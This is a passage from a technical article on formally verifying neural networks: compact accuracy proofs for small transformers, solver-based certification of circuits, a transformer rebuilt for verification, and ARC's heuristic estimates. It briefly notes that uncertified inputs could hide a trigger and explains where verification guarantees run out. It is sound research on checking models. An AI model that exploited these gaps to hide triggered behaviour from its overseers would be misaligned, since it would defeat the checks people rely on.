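- the sum for 40, 7, 7, 5 is A + 2g(7)
- the sum for 40, 12, 12, 5 is A + 2g(12)
- the sum for 40, 7, 12, 5 is A + g(7) + g(12), exactly halfway between the other two

If the first two sums are positive, the third must be too. A model that is right on 40, 7, 7, 5 and on 40, 12, 12, 5 is therefore right on 40, 7, 12, 5, so C does not have to run the model on that last sequence. This version ignores the tokens' positions. The full proof accounts for them by assuming the least favourable order.

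C therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 combinations in which the other token is smaller than the largest, and C checks each with various numbers of copies. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

C then counts the inputs whose tokens pass the check. For example, 3 × 40 × 40 = 4,800 inputs contain 40 once, end in 5, and have two other tokens smaller than 40, since 40 can be in any of three positions. If 38 of the 40 possible smaller tokens pass, C counts 3 × 38 × 38 = 4,332 of these inputs as correct and the other 468 as errors, although the model may well get many of those 468 right. Counting them as errors keeps the bound sound but lowers it.

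The cubic proof saves much more computation on longer inputs. The group trained further models to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 integers, and the cubic proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. For 20 integers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. Gross told Filan that the cubic proof needs only one insight about the mechanism, that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token.

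### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to check two tokens at a time instead of three, assume the worst case for the third, and count an input as an error if the second-largest token was too close to the largest. They tried 102 proof strategies in all, and the table gives averages over the 151 models for some of these strategies.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
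|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 63.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 0.0003% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |

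The cubic proof uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the number of operations by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points, even with the best techniques.

The averaging trick deals with a quantity that appears in two places. Suppose one part of the model contributes −y to the right answer's lead, where y lies between 0 and 10, and another part contributes y plus a term between −1 and 1. The total is always at least −1. But a program that computes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 10 in the first and y = 0 in the second, which gives a lower bound of −11. Moving the average of the second part into the first cancels the two ys and leaves only the small term, so the program gets −1. To use the trick, the analyst has to know which quantities vary a lot and which barely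 vary, and learns this by studying the mechanism.

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is meant to measure how much a proof leaves to brute calculation. It counts the free values still needed to describe the model's behaviour, assuming that the structure used in the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of 64^4 inputs, a total of 64^5, or 2^30. The cubic proof describes the model with five tables for attention, copying and the direct path, which together hold 12,800 numbers, about 2^14.

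Proofs that leave fewer dimensions unexplained tend to be shorter. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tends to be stronger for models that match the explanation more closely. The sub-cubic proofs can treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern based on token size, and in the clearest case the strength of that pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between models. Across different types of proof, however, those that use more of the explanation give weaker bounds because they also discard more detail.

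### Small errors that compound

The single pattern approximates the table of attention scores very closely and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Gross thinks replacing the whole table with this pattern would even make the models slightly better. But the remaining patterns are not exactly zero, so a proof has to show that they don't make the models worse.

The table is the product of four matrices, and the shortest proofs have to avoid multiplying them out. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix separately. The error in each approximation was small and looked random. Without information on how these errors combine, C has to allow for the worst case, and the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

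For example, we can multiply two lists of 32 numbers, each 0.1 or −0.1, pair by pair and add up the results. The total is typically about 0.06 in magnitude if the signs are unrelated, but 0.32 if they all match, which is √32, or about 5.7, times as large. Multiplying four matrices nests three such sums, so a bound based only on the size of the entries could be about 180 times too large (5.7³).

In a one-layer model, C can multiply the matrices and check that the leftover errors stay small. Deeper networks have non-linear functions between the matrices, so there is no single product to compute. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. This seems to be the most serious obstacle to the approach, because it would remain even if analysts fully understood every mechanism the network uses to perform its task.

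Gross told Filan that researchers could fine-tune a network to remove noise that serves no purpose, but could not remove interference from other circuits this way, because the network uses those circuits for other tasks. Another option, he said, is to check a random sample of the leftovers, which would give a guarantee that holds with high probability. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that funded the project, has gone further, working on estimates that come with no guarantee.

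### An MLP that approximates an integral

The models above have no MLP, the hardest part of a transformer to explain. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that do have an MLP and that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but had checked the step in between only by running the model on every input.

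The network represents numbers as angles around a circle, at a few different frequencies. For a frequency k, a neuron with its own angle φᵢ computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)), multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. It then adds to the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). Yip and colleagues noticed that the angle on the output side is almost exactly double the one on the input side, and that the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. A sum over evenly spread angles approximates an integral, and this one has a simple value:

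∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

To see why, let θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. The integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). Expanding the second cosine gives a sine term and a cosine term. The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry. The cosine term integrates to cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔. The result is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer.

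Each neuron therefore acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, which also makes it possible to bound the error. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear and contributes nothing to the integral, so it is easy to handle separately. The slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2, so at an angle φ the rectangle for neuron i is off by at most 2|φ − φᵢ|. Adding up these errors takes a single pass through the neurons and gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. A further term allows for output angles that are not exactly double.

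For the four frequencies of the main model, the bound on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. The group ran every input and found that the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The bound is informative, since anything below 100% is better than knowing nothing, but it is very loose. One reason is that crowded rectangles partly make up for gaps next to them, and the group had no way to account for this that took little compute. They trained 151 models, and in 100 of them the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron.

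The theorem is about how well the neurons approximate the integral, so it doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy. It also leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. The factor that depends on a − b, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, should leave the right answer's score barely above the others for some pairs of numbers. Yet a formula without this factor fitted the scores better, with an R² of 0.98 instead of 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal at double the main frequency, which supports the right answer where the main signal is weak.

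Earlier researchers had distinguished two algorithms for modular addition. They thought that networks with fixed attention used "pizza", the algorithm Yip and colleagues analysed, and that networks with learned attention could use another called "clock". In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They assume that each first-layer neuron receives a sum of two waves, one for a and one for b. They prove that the inputs to a set of neurons with the same frequency form a flat disc if the two waves have the same phase in each neuron, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if the phases vary independently. The representation that defines "clock" cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions.

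They then examined published examples of both kinds of network. In each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, as expected for a disc. The integral might therefore describe networks with learned attention too. But the evidence that trained networks meet the assumptions is statistical, and the study gives no bound on the networks' accuracy.

### Group operations and three competing explanations

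Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. Another group operation combines two rearrangements of five objects by doing one after the other. The set of all 120 rearrangements is called S₅. A network trained on S₅ receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the result of doing y and then x. There are 14,400 possible inputs.

Two research teams published different explanations of the same small networks. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply those matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron tracks a set called a coset, such as all the rearrangements that move object 2 to place 4. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had identified real properties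 of individual neurons, but that neither had explained how the neurons work together.

In the simplest case of their own explanation, the network gives each of the numbers 1 to 5 its own value α. It has 25 neurons, one for each pair (i, j):

neuron (i, j) = ReLU(α(x⁻¹(i)) − α(y(j)))

Here y(j) is where y moves object j, and x⁻¹(i) is the place from which x moves an object to place i. If these are the same place, then applying y and then x moves j to i, and the neuron outputs 0. When the neuron is active, it lowers the score of every answer that moves j to i.

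The network therefore always picks the right answer. The five neurons (z(j), j) determine the penalty for each answer z. For the right answer, all five output zero. For a wrong answer, the five differences inside the ReLUs sum to zero, because each value of α is added once and subtracted once. These differences are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and its neuron penalizes the wrong answer.

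Wu and colleagues turned this explanation into a program. Given labels for each neuron's role, it builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the problem is symmetric, running the idealised network once gives the right answer's lead on every input. The program then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 8, the real network must be right too. Wrong labels cannot produce a false guarantee, because they only make the calculated difference larger or the lead smaller.

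The team trained 100 networks on S₅. For 45 of them the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and for about half it guaranteed nothing. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The time saved is modest here but grows with the size of the group. A program based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

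In many of the networks without a good bound, the team found that some of the (i, j) pairs were missing or that different neurons used different values of α. The explanation was wrong for these networks, and the team discovered this because the proof failed. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

Intervention experiments had not exposed such gaps. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support the coset explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that explanation could not be true, the results still favored it. However, the bound of 0% does not refute the coset explanation. All the networks do have the coset property, and someone else might make better choices when turning the informal explanation into a program.

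### From accuracy to structure

The theorems for the largest-number and group networks are about accuracy, which is a behavioural property. The structural explanation helps the analyst design the program. A high accuracy bound from that program then supports the explanation indirectly, because a short proof tends to work only if the weights closely match the explanation. Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, which seems fair, but such a bound does not prove the explanation correct.

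The two absolute-value networks show that a proof can correctly establish what a network computes even when the analyst is wrong about its structure. Suppose an analyst believes that the skip network, 2 ReLU(x) − x, adds the positive part of x to the negative part. Her program could build the two-neuron network as the ideal and use algebra to show that the two outputs never differ. This would prove, with little computation, that the skip network computes the absolute value of every number. Her account of the internals would still be wrong, because no single component of the skip network holds the negative part.

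Pessimal ablation can establish one kind of structural claim, however. In some of the sub-cubic proofs, C replaces the direct path's contribution with the least favourable one over all possible last tokens. On every input that such a proof certifies, the direct path cannot overturn the right answer, even if an experimenter patches in its value from any other input. No amount of sampled patching could establish that. But this says only that the path doesn't matter to the answer on those inputs, not how the rest of the model finds the answer. (Researchers who use automated solvers make a circuit's agreement with the full network the statement to be proved.)

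A guarantee of 95.3% also leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncertified, and a hidden trigger could be among them. C bounds each class of inputs separately before combining the bounds, so an analyst can get a guarantee for a single class, though it may be weak.

The proofs also don't account for rounding. Gross and colleagues prove their theorem for exact real numbers, but computers round the result of every step, both in the model and in C. The group explains how to bound the effect of rounding with existing methods but leaves that work for later. A strict verifier would want it done, and would probably also want a computer to check the theorem.

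### An attempt on a small language model

Researchers wrote each of these programs by hand for a particular task and architecture. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate the writing, and tests parts of it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The proposal relies on a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to rebuild the activations at many layers.

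For each text in a dataset, the crosscoder's features predict what the activations should be at every layer, and therefore how well the model should do. To turn this into a proof, a program has to limit how far the real activations can stray from the prediction. If eₗ is the largest possible error at layer l, then

eₗ ≤ Kₗ eₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference, and tₗ is the error in the crosscoder's account of that layer. Errors compound here too. If ten layers in a row could each triple a difference, a small error at the start could become about 59,000 times larger.

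The program would do less work if it treated each feature separately instead of each text, but this is valid only if features hardly interact. The researchers therefore assumed that each MLP neuron responds only to its strongest feature, and counted the effect of all other features as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Penalizing interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance at that layer, compared with 10% without the penalty.

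These improvements do not lead to a useful guarantee for the whole model. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous across all layers. The researchers have a full formula for interactions in the MLP layers but only a preliminary version for attention. They don't expect the current procedure to give useful bounds in practice, and they expect better bounds to require longer proofs.

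Gross told Filan in March 2025 that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs. The crosscoder study did not find one either, but compact proofs with useful bounds for a whole network still cover only small models trained on mathematical tasks, where every input has an exactly defined right answer. The crosscoder proof would instead bound the model's average loss on a fixed collection of texts, so even a tight bound would not rule out bad behaviour on other texts.

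## Circuits checked by automated solvers

Each compact proof required researchers to write a program and prove a theorem about one kind of network. General-purpose solvers automate most of this work. The user supplies a network and a specification, and the solver searches for a proof or a counterexample. A circuit and the network it came from can be combined into one larger network, so a solver can also check whether the two agree.

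### How a solver reaches an answer

A solver takes the specification as a condition on the input and a description of the forbidden outputs. For the absolute-value networks, the input condition might be that x lies between −3 and 3, and the forbidden outputs might be all negative numbers. The solver then returns a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or "unknown" if it runs out of time or stops without deciding.

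Leading solvers combine bound propagation with branching. The crudest form of bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each part, left the output of the skip network, 2 ReLU(x) − x, anywhere between −3 and 9. Straight lines do better. For x between −3 and 3, ReLU(x) is never below x/2 and never above (x + 3)/2. Replacing ReLU(x) with these lines gives

lower bound: 2 · x/2 − x = 0

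upper bound: 2 · (x + 3)/2 − x = 3

Both bounds are exact. The lines 0 and x also stay below ReLU(x), but either would give a lower bound of only −3, so solvers adjust the slopes to make the bound as tight as they can.

Other properties need branching as well. Suppose we want to prove that the skip network and the two-neuron network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), always agree. The straight-line bounds place both outputs between 0 and 3, which shows only that the outputs differ by at most 3. The solver therefore splits the problem at x = 0, where the neurons switch on or off. Both networks reduce to x when x is positive and to −x when it is negative, so the difference is 0 in each case, which completes the proof. In larger networks, the solver keeps splitting the cases that its bounds don't settle. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2^n cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds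 settle most of them early.

### How large the networks can be

An annual competition compares these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16. Some of these properties are weak guarantees because they let only a single pixel change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

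The benchmark for vision transformers is much smaller. Its two networks have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each, and they use a simpler operation in place of the usual layer normalisation. Each property allows every colour value in a small image to change by 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 such properties, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The benchmark excludes images that a basic method could handle, so this result covers only the harder cases.

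Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The designers had also excluded most images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark may not expose a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. A verification method can be sound in theory while the software that implements it has bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect or unsupported answers from one unfinished tool, 94 from the tool in fourth place, and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, which its developers wrote mostly with an AI coding agent over two months, had none. In the longer term, the organisers want solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

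Solvers also still often return "unknown". For a new benchmark, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers that had been trained to make verification easier. About 5% remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

### Certifying that a circuit matches its network

A circuit can match the full network on a sampled input but not on a nearby one. For example, a circuit could keep the neuron ReLU(x) from the two-neuron network and set the other neuron to zero. This circuit and the network both return 0.2 at x = 0.2, but at x = −0.3 the circuit returns 0 and the network returns 0.3.

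Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region, while everything outside the circuit is fixed at constant values. With δ = 0.1, the circuit above is input-robust for x between 0.1 and 0.3, but not for x between −0.3 and 0.7.

They call a circuit patching-robust if it tolerates a range of patched values. The circuit's own input now stays fixed, while the components outside it can take any values that the full network produces on some input in the region. In the example, we keep x at 0.2 and give the other neuron the value it takes on any input between −0.3 and 0.7. This value ranges from 0 to 0.3, so the output ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and the circuit fails the test. The definition avoids an arbitrary choice between zeros and averages, but it covers only values from inputs near a chosen one. The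 experiments on the IOI circuit, by contrast, patched in values from quite different sentences.

Standard solvers take a single network as input, so Hadad and colleagues build one that contains both the circuit and the full network. For input robustness, they feed both the same input and use the solver to check whether the outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit gets the fixed image and the full network gets any image in the region. Extra connections then carry the full network's activations into the circuit's copy for every component outside the circuit. With a third branch, the solver can check both properties at once.

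The group tested this on four small image networks with 8 to 72 components each. The components were single neurons in one network and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the other three. The search starts from the whole network and tries to remove each component in turn. One version removes a component if the remaining circuit still matches the network on three sampled images. The other removes it only if the solver proves that the circuit matches throughout a small region around each image.

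| Task | Average circuit size, sampling | Average circuit size, solver | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Average time with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average. All the circuits from the solver version were robust because the search accepts only circuits with a proof. The informative result is that so many sampled circuits failed, even though the regions were tiny and the certified circuits needed only a few more components.

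The percentages depend on the specification. In the three classification tasks, the test compared only the right class's score, with a tolerance of 2 or 5 points, so a certified circuit could still choose a different class from the network. On handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the right class to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. Only 6% were robust when every class's score had to stay within 4 points.

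The size of the region matters even more. When pixel values in the digit images could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits grew to an average of about 29 of the network's 34 neurons (hidden layers of 13 and 11, plus ten outputs). A guarantee over a wider domain may therefore require a circuit so large that it no longer simplifies the network.

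Patching robustness gave similar results. Circuits found with zeros or averages passed between 33% and 63% of the time, excluding solver timeouts. On photographs, 31% of the checks timed out, the certified search took about 90 minutes, and every method kept around 65 of the 72 filters.

### Four grades of minimality

A circuit that includes the whole network is always faithful, so a useful certificate should also limit the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

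- **Quasi-minimal:** removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component breaks it.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components breaks it.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Their exclusive-or network, which returns x2, separates all four. Its six components are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2 (exclusive-or), and v6 = 0. A circuit counts as faithful if it also returns x2 on all four possible inputs.

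| Faithful circuit | Strongest grade | Why it fails the next grade |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | Removing v6 changes nothing |
| v1, v2, v3 | Locally minimal | Removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is enough |
| v2, v4 | Subset-minimal | v1 alone is smaller |
| v1 | Cardinally minimal | – |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, the first five components, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of them changes the output on some input.

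They also show how a search can get stuck. Suppose the search tries removing each component in turn, from v6 to v1, and keeps a removal only if the circuit still works. It removes v6, but then removing any other single component breaks the circuit. The search ends with five components, although v1 alone would be enough.

Stronger grades of minimality require more checks, each of which is a separate problem for the solver. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 checks. A single pass through the components takes 72 checks. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality but could take 2,628 checks.

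A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The exclusive-or network violates this condition, because v1 alone is faithful but v1 with v2 is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the solver checks input and patching robustness together, the patching region includes the input region, and every mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region also occurs on a single input there. The requirement about mixtures is hard to meet. For example, in the two-neuron network with x between −3 and 3, each neuron can have the value 3, but no input gives both neurons that value.

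Where the condition holds, they can also look for the smallest circuit by finding groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Suppose a network breaks if it loses a, both b and c, or both b and d. Every faithful circuit must then contain a, at least one of b and c, and at least one of b and d. The smallest set that meets these requirements is a and b, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two components. If the solver certifies that a and b together are faithful, they form a smallest possible circuit.

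This argument also supports the strong reading of necessity. In the example, every faithful circuit must include *a*, at the chosen tolerance and over the chosen region. But the inference depends on the condition, and it fails for *v1* in the exclusive-or network.

The group tried this method on the digit network and checked sets of up to three components, which took thousands of solver calls for each image. Each result was a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs, the circuit from the simple search matched that limit, which proves that it was as small as possible. In one case, the procedure returned an empty circuit because the specification was so loose that no components were needed to satisfy it.

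### Rebuilding a transformer for the solver

Language models contain several operations that solvers handle badly. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changes the model to avoid them.

| Standard operation | Problem for a solver | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations | Division by a square root | None: Somani removes it after training |
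| Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions | Exponentials | Sparsemax, which consists of linear pieces |
| GELU, the neurons' non-linear function | A smooth curve | LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines |
| Attention scores | Products of two unknown quantities | A short program that selects positions |

The last replacement applies only to the attention heads in the circuit. The program picks positions using simple rules based on which tokens are present and their order. Learned weights still determine what each head copies from those positions.

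Somani verifies four properties of how a circuit chooses between a few candidate tokens, such as a single and a double quotation mark. These properties do not cover the rest of the vocabulary.

- **Equivalence:** on every prompt in the domain, the circuit makes the same choice as a reference program.
- **Invariance:** on every pair of prompts that differ only in irrelevant content, the circuit makes the same choice.
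- **Edge necessity:** for every connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which setting that connection to zero changes the choice.
- **Robustness:** on every prompt, the choice survives any change to the final residual stream that moves each coordinate by at most ε.

The first test used transformers with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. One task was to close a quotation with the matching mark, and the other was to close a square or curly bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs. Circuits with three connections for quotes and six for brackets passed all four checks. Running the circuit on all 128 inputs would also settle equivalence. The solver is more useful for robustness, because robustness covers infinitely many changes.

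These small models also show why normalisation is an obstacle. Somani first tried a substitute for layer normalisation made of linear pieces. For a second model trained with this substitute, the solver returned "unknown" on robustness for both tasks. It found no change that altered the circuit's choice, but half of the inputs lay so close to a boundary between two linear pieces that the proof method could not cover them. A model with no normalisation passed the robustness check at every tested value of ε.

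Over 5,000 further training steps, Somani replaced all 25 normalisation operations in a model the size of GPT-2 small with multiplication by fixed numbers, which can then be merged into the weights of the next layer. This raised the model's loss by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. An otherwise comparable model with standard components had a loss of 3.1340, so most of the difference came from the other changes.

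### Why the bracket task needed every attention head

Somani then searched this larger model for circuits and tested each one on prompts not used in the search. The first bracket circuit got 247 of 256 prompts right. A second search with more data found one that got 255 of 256 right. The third bracket circuit got all 512 prompts right, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The third quote circuit had 17 connections and got one of 512 prompts wrong.

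Both tasks call for the same algorithm, finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so task difficulty cannot explain the difference. Somani attributes the difference to how the model spreads each behaviour over its parts. This describes the difference more than it explains it, since the experiments don't show why brackets would be spread more widely than quotes.

The result also doesn't prove that an exact bracket circuit needs 144 heads. After the earlier near misses, the third search prioritized circuits that chose correctly by a wide margin and considered size only after that, so a different search might find a smaller exact circuit. Still, the near misses show that the usual standards can be too lenient, because a circuit with one error in 256 prompts would look excellent by them and fail verification.

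### Why training went around the program

Since the search had not produced a small exact circuit, Somani built one for the quote task. The domain was a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each type of quotation mark. Somani started with a circuit of two attention heads and replaced their attention scores with programs, then trained the whole model further until it again gave the right answer on every prompt. But deleting both programs afterward changed none of the model's choices.

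An audit of the unmodified model explained most of this. With both heads set to zero, the model still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it already had another route to the answer. The new training had extended that route to the remaining 24 prompts. Training rewards right answers reached by any route, so nothing forced the model to depend on the programs. Penalising the model for succeeding without the programs made it less confident but did not change its choices.

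The 8,000-parameter models also learned to bypass the programs during ordinary training. When Somani penalised this, the behaviour moved to another head. He solved the problem at the small scale by replacing that head as well and using stronger penalties.

For the larger model, Somani trained only the weights that the program heads use to copy information. Deleting the heads removes the effect of those weights and leaves the rest of the model exactly as it was before training. The experiment's design therefore proves, without any measurement, that training did not create a new way around the programs. The old route remains, however, and still gives 1,256 right answers when the program heads are deleted.

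### The three-connection circuit and its certificate

A final search on the same 1,280 prompts dropped one of the two program heads and left a circuit with three connections:

token embeddings → first MLP layer → program head in layer 7 → scores of the two quotation marks

It resembles the string-closing circuit that OpenAI researchers found in a weight-sparse transformer.

The circuit passed all four checks. Deleting any one connection changed the choice on 640 prompts. The complete verification took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier method took about 494 seconds just to write out the formulas for one prompt. The new method is fast because it leaves the solver almost nothing to search. Each prompt fixes which positions the program selects, and exact arithmetic with fractions then determines which of its two straight lines each LeakyReLU neuron is on, so only addition and multiplication remain.

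Without normalisation, the robustness check also reduces to a short formula. The score of each candidate token is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final residual stream, plus a constant. Let u_d and u_s be the weights for the double and the single quotation mark, and suppose the double mark leads by a margin m. The largest change that the choice is certain to survive, called the certified radius, is

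ρ = m / ‖u_d − u_s‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, with u_d = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and u_s = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.3). The difference is (0.8, −0.4, −0.2), and its absolute values add up to 1.4. If the margin is 0.028, the radius is 0.028/1.4 = 0.02. The most harmful change lowers the first coordinate and raises the other two. At a size of 0.01 per coordinate, it reduces the margin by 0.014, and the double mark still wins. At 0.02 it reduces the margin by 0.028, which produces a tie.

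Across the 1,280 prompts, the certified radius ranged from 0.0151 to 0.0364, so the circuit passed at the chosen ε of 0.01. This guarantee covers only changes at the end of the computation. Changes to the prompt or to earlier activations could have much larger effects by the time they reach the final stream.

### What a circuit certificate leaves open

Each of these certificates proves agreement on a stated domain, and some also prove that the parts of a circuit are needed or that the circuit is minimal. These proofs do not automatically extend to a wider domain or another model. For example, the solver found an artificial input of at most three tokens, outside the 1,280 prompts, on which Somani's circuit fails. The verified model also differs from GPT-2: its attention and neurons are different, it has no normalisation, and one of its heads runs a program that was not learned through training.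 Somani therefore does not claim that the original model contains a three-connection circuit.

A certified circuit isn't necessarily the only mechanism, either. Edge necessity means that the circuit fails without a connection when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. In the complete model, the old route can take over. Minimality also doesn't rule out alternatives, as the exclusive-or network shows. To certify that there is no other route, a solver would have to prove that the rest of the network fails when the circuit is removed. For the program head, this claim is false on 98% of the prompts.

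The alternative route for quotes may share some early steps with the circuit. When Somani deleted the whole circuit from the earlier search, not just its two heads, the model chose correctly on only 710 of the 1,280 prompts, compared with the 640 it would get by always choosing the same mark.

Solvers can also help check whether a human description of a circuit is right, if the description is precise enough. In another experiment, Somani took quote and bracket circuits from the weight-sparse transformers, trained a small ReLU network to imitate each one, and then searched for a short program that describes what the circuit does. Both programs matched every example used to find them. The solver proved that the bracket program is equivalent to its ReLU network throughout a bounded domain, but it found a three-token input that refutes the quote program: an exclamation mark, a double quotation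 mark and another exclamation mark. For that input, the circuit chooses a single quotation mark, while the program chooses a double one.

Even the verified bracket program describes only which choice the circuit makes, not how it makes it. In the rebuilt model, the attention head runs the program itself, so the description of the attention step is correct by construction. The first MLP layer still consists of ordinary trained neurons, and the certificate does not describe what they represent.

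The image circuits come with even less explanation, since their certificates only list which components to keep. Hadad and colleagues examined one filter that was in the certified circuit for a photograph of a bird but not in the sampled circuit. It was strongly active in the part of the image where a small disturbance was concentrated, and they suggest it may help stabilise the signal. They present this as an informal observation about one image, and no solver has checked it.

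## Estimates that replace proofs

Compact proofs and solver certificates so far cover only small networks or narrow domains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, doubts that better techniques will change this. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside that work in 2024, calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC instead tries to estimate a network's behaviour by reasoning from its weights. These mechanistic estimates require less than a proof does, but they carry no guarantee.

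### Why proofs about large networks may be out of reach

Much of what happens inside a network is irrelevant to the behaviour an analyst wants to prove something about. But all the parts interact, and a proof has to account for every interaction, even the incidental ones. The analyst must assume the worst about any interaction they can't show is harmless, which is why small errors compounded in the shortest proofs by Gross and colleagues.

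Incidental interactions usually do little harm because nothing coordinates them, so they roughly cancel out. But it is hard to prove that nothing coordinates them. ARC compares this with the digits of π. Each digit from 0 to 9 seems to appear a tenth of the time, as if the digits were random, but in 2024 mathematicians considered a proof of this out of reach. The outputs of some cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, also look random, and no one can prove why.

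Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they study circuits. In InceptionV1, an early neuron that detects curves feeds into a later one, and the weights between them suggest that the later neuron also responds to curves. To prove this, researchers would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. In practice, they assume there isn't one unless somebody finds it, and ARC wants to develop a method for reasoning this way.

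### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

A heuristic explanation lists the structure that people have found in a network and treats everything else as unstructured. Typically, this means assuming that two quantities are independent unless someone knows of a connection between them. Researchers can then calculate a best guess from these assumptions. The guess is defeasible, meaning that it may change when someone points out more structure.

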